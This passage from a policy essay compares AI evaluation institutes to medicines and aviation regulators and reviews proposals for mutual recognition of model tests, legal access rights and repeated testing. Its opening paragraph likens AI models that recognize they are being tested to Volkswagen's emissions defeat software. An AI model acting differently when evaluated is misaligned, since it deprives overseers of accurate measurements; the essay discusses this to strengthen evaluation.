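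Products other than AI models have also behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by testing American versions on the road. The closest equivalent to road testing for AI is to make tests resemble ordinary use and to study what models do after release. Investigators were eventually able to find Volkswagen's software, but a model's ability to recognize a test may come from its training without anyone having written it. No complete solution exists yet. The network advises evaluators to report any sign that a model has recognized a test, and accepts that a model may do so without its output mentioning it.

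Because methods are unsettled, AI institutes have good reason to begin with small pieces of work, as medicines regulators did with laboratory results and factory inspections. They could start with tests that have clear right answers, such as whether an agent broke into a practice computer. They are much further from common methods for human uplift studies, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. The survey of middle powers found only two provisions on such studies in its sample.

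When access is voluntary, a developer can respond to criticism from an institute by withholding its next model. The institute then has a reason to be lenient, and other governments can't easily tell whether it was. The FDA doesn't have this problem because a company that refuses to submit its data can't sell the drug. A contract covering several future models would help somewhat, but a legal right of access would help much more.

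AI institutes could ease the secrecy problem by sharing confidential results with a few named officials in each country, as WHO does. But some test questions could help a person build a weapon, and others would lose their value if they ended up in a model's training data. The institutes could give partners the scoring rules and a few examples, or let them inspect the rest in person, but partners would then have to take more on trust than a medicines regulator does.

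Few countries have leading AI developers, so most would always rely on other countries' work and have little to offer in return. Aviation has a similar imbalance, and many countries without an aircraft industry still use approvals from the FAA or EASA. An institute in a country without a leading developer can still test how models handle local languages, laws and types of fraud, much as a small medicines regulator checks what depends on local conditions.

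The comparison is weakest on how much protection a country gets by refusing an import. A country can keep a rejected aircraft out of its airspace, but if it stops a company from offering an AI model locally, someone abroad could still use the model to attack the country's computers. Each government therefore has more reason to care about how well other countries test AI models before release.

### Proposals and laws

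*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying governments instead of companies or models. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country's rules and oversight met minimum standards. Countries could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country specialized chips. A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate.

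National regulators would still deal with the companies, so developers would not have to show their secrets to an international inspector. A country without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for it. The plan borrows from bodies such as ICAO, and certifying a regulator resembles WHO's listing of regulatory authorities.

The import ban would give countries a strong reason to join, but it looks hard to enforce. AI now helps write so much software that a customs officer could hardly tell which goods involved an uncertified model. Governments would also have to agree on minimum standards, which Trager and colleagues treat as a condition for starting. They suggest a small group could begin and others join later, but no such organization exists yet.

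Later proposals are more modest. *Looking ahead* (2025), a University of Oxford paper on cooperation between the EU AI Office and UK AISI, suggests that the two align their methods so that each can recognize the other's measurements of risk. This seems the most realistic form of recognition for now. The UK could accept an EU finding that a model solved 46 percent of the tasks and still decide for itself whether that was too many.

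Institutes could also specialize. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that one might work on biological risks while another studies the inner workings of models. Adan and colleagues want every participant in a joint exercise to have direct access to the model and to lead at least one part. Their proposal would require more resources at first, but more institutes could then check the specialists' work.

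The EU has written one form of cross-border acceptance into law. Article 39 of the AI Act lets an assessment body in another country do the work of an EU-approved one if the EU has an agreement with that country. The body must meet the Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Under such an agreement, a Japanese laboratory could check a product against European rules, much as the FAA finds that a Boeing meets them. But Article 39 concerns assessments of "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that identify people by their faces. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models separately, so Article 39 wouldn't require the office to accept CAISI's tests of a new chatbot.

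Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would do this without binding federal safety standards.
- Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
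- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Each would supply something that recognition currently lacks. The power to block a model would let the United States act on its own tests. The SAFE AI Act could give the American regulator the full access that a lead institute needs. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, because it would create an American approval that other governments could recognize or refuse, the same choice EASA faces when the United States approves a new Boeing aircraft.

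### Sharing tests and repeating them

Developers have good reasons to want fewer rounds of testing, because they would otherwise have to set up access differently for every institute and answer the same questions repeatedly. Governments also have few experts to spare, and each extra institute with early access is another place from which secrets could leak. Delay matters more than it does for aircraft, because an airliner may stay on sale for decades while a developer may replace a model within months. If ten institutes each took three weeks, one after another, testing would take 30 weeks, and the developer might have a newer model by then.

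Yet the network's first exercise is good evidence for repeating tests. Three institutes ran the same test and found the error in Singapore's setup by comparing the details. If Singapore had been the only tester, it might have reported 89.9 percent on the math problems and never discovered the error. Thurnherr also warns that avoiding all duplication could create a research "monoculture". Institutes that share a flawed judge or a task that models recognize would all make the same mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did when they worked from the same specification.

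There is also a political reason. CAISI takes part in the network partly to "counter authoritarian influence" and says it will continue to advocate for US interests there, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). An institute with such aims can still measure a model accurately, but if most leading models come from American companies and only CAISI tests them, other governments can't check whether those aims affected the results.

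The choice can differ from test to test. An automated test costs little to rerun, so it makes sense for two or three institutes to run it at the same time, each with its own prompts and judges. A study that needs hundreds of volunteers or scarce biologists is too expensive to repeat each time. One institute could run it and give the others the raw data to analyze themselves, as drug companies do for the FDA. The American and British institutes already tested an Anthropic model together in 2024 (Hersey, 2024, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*), and neither had to accept the other's conclusions unseen.
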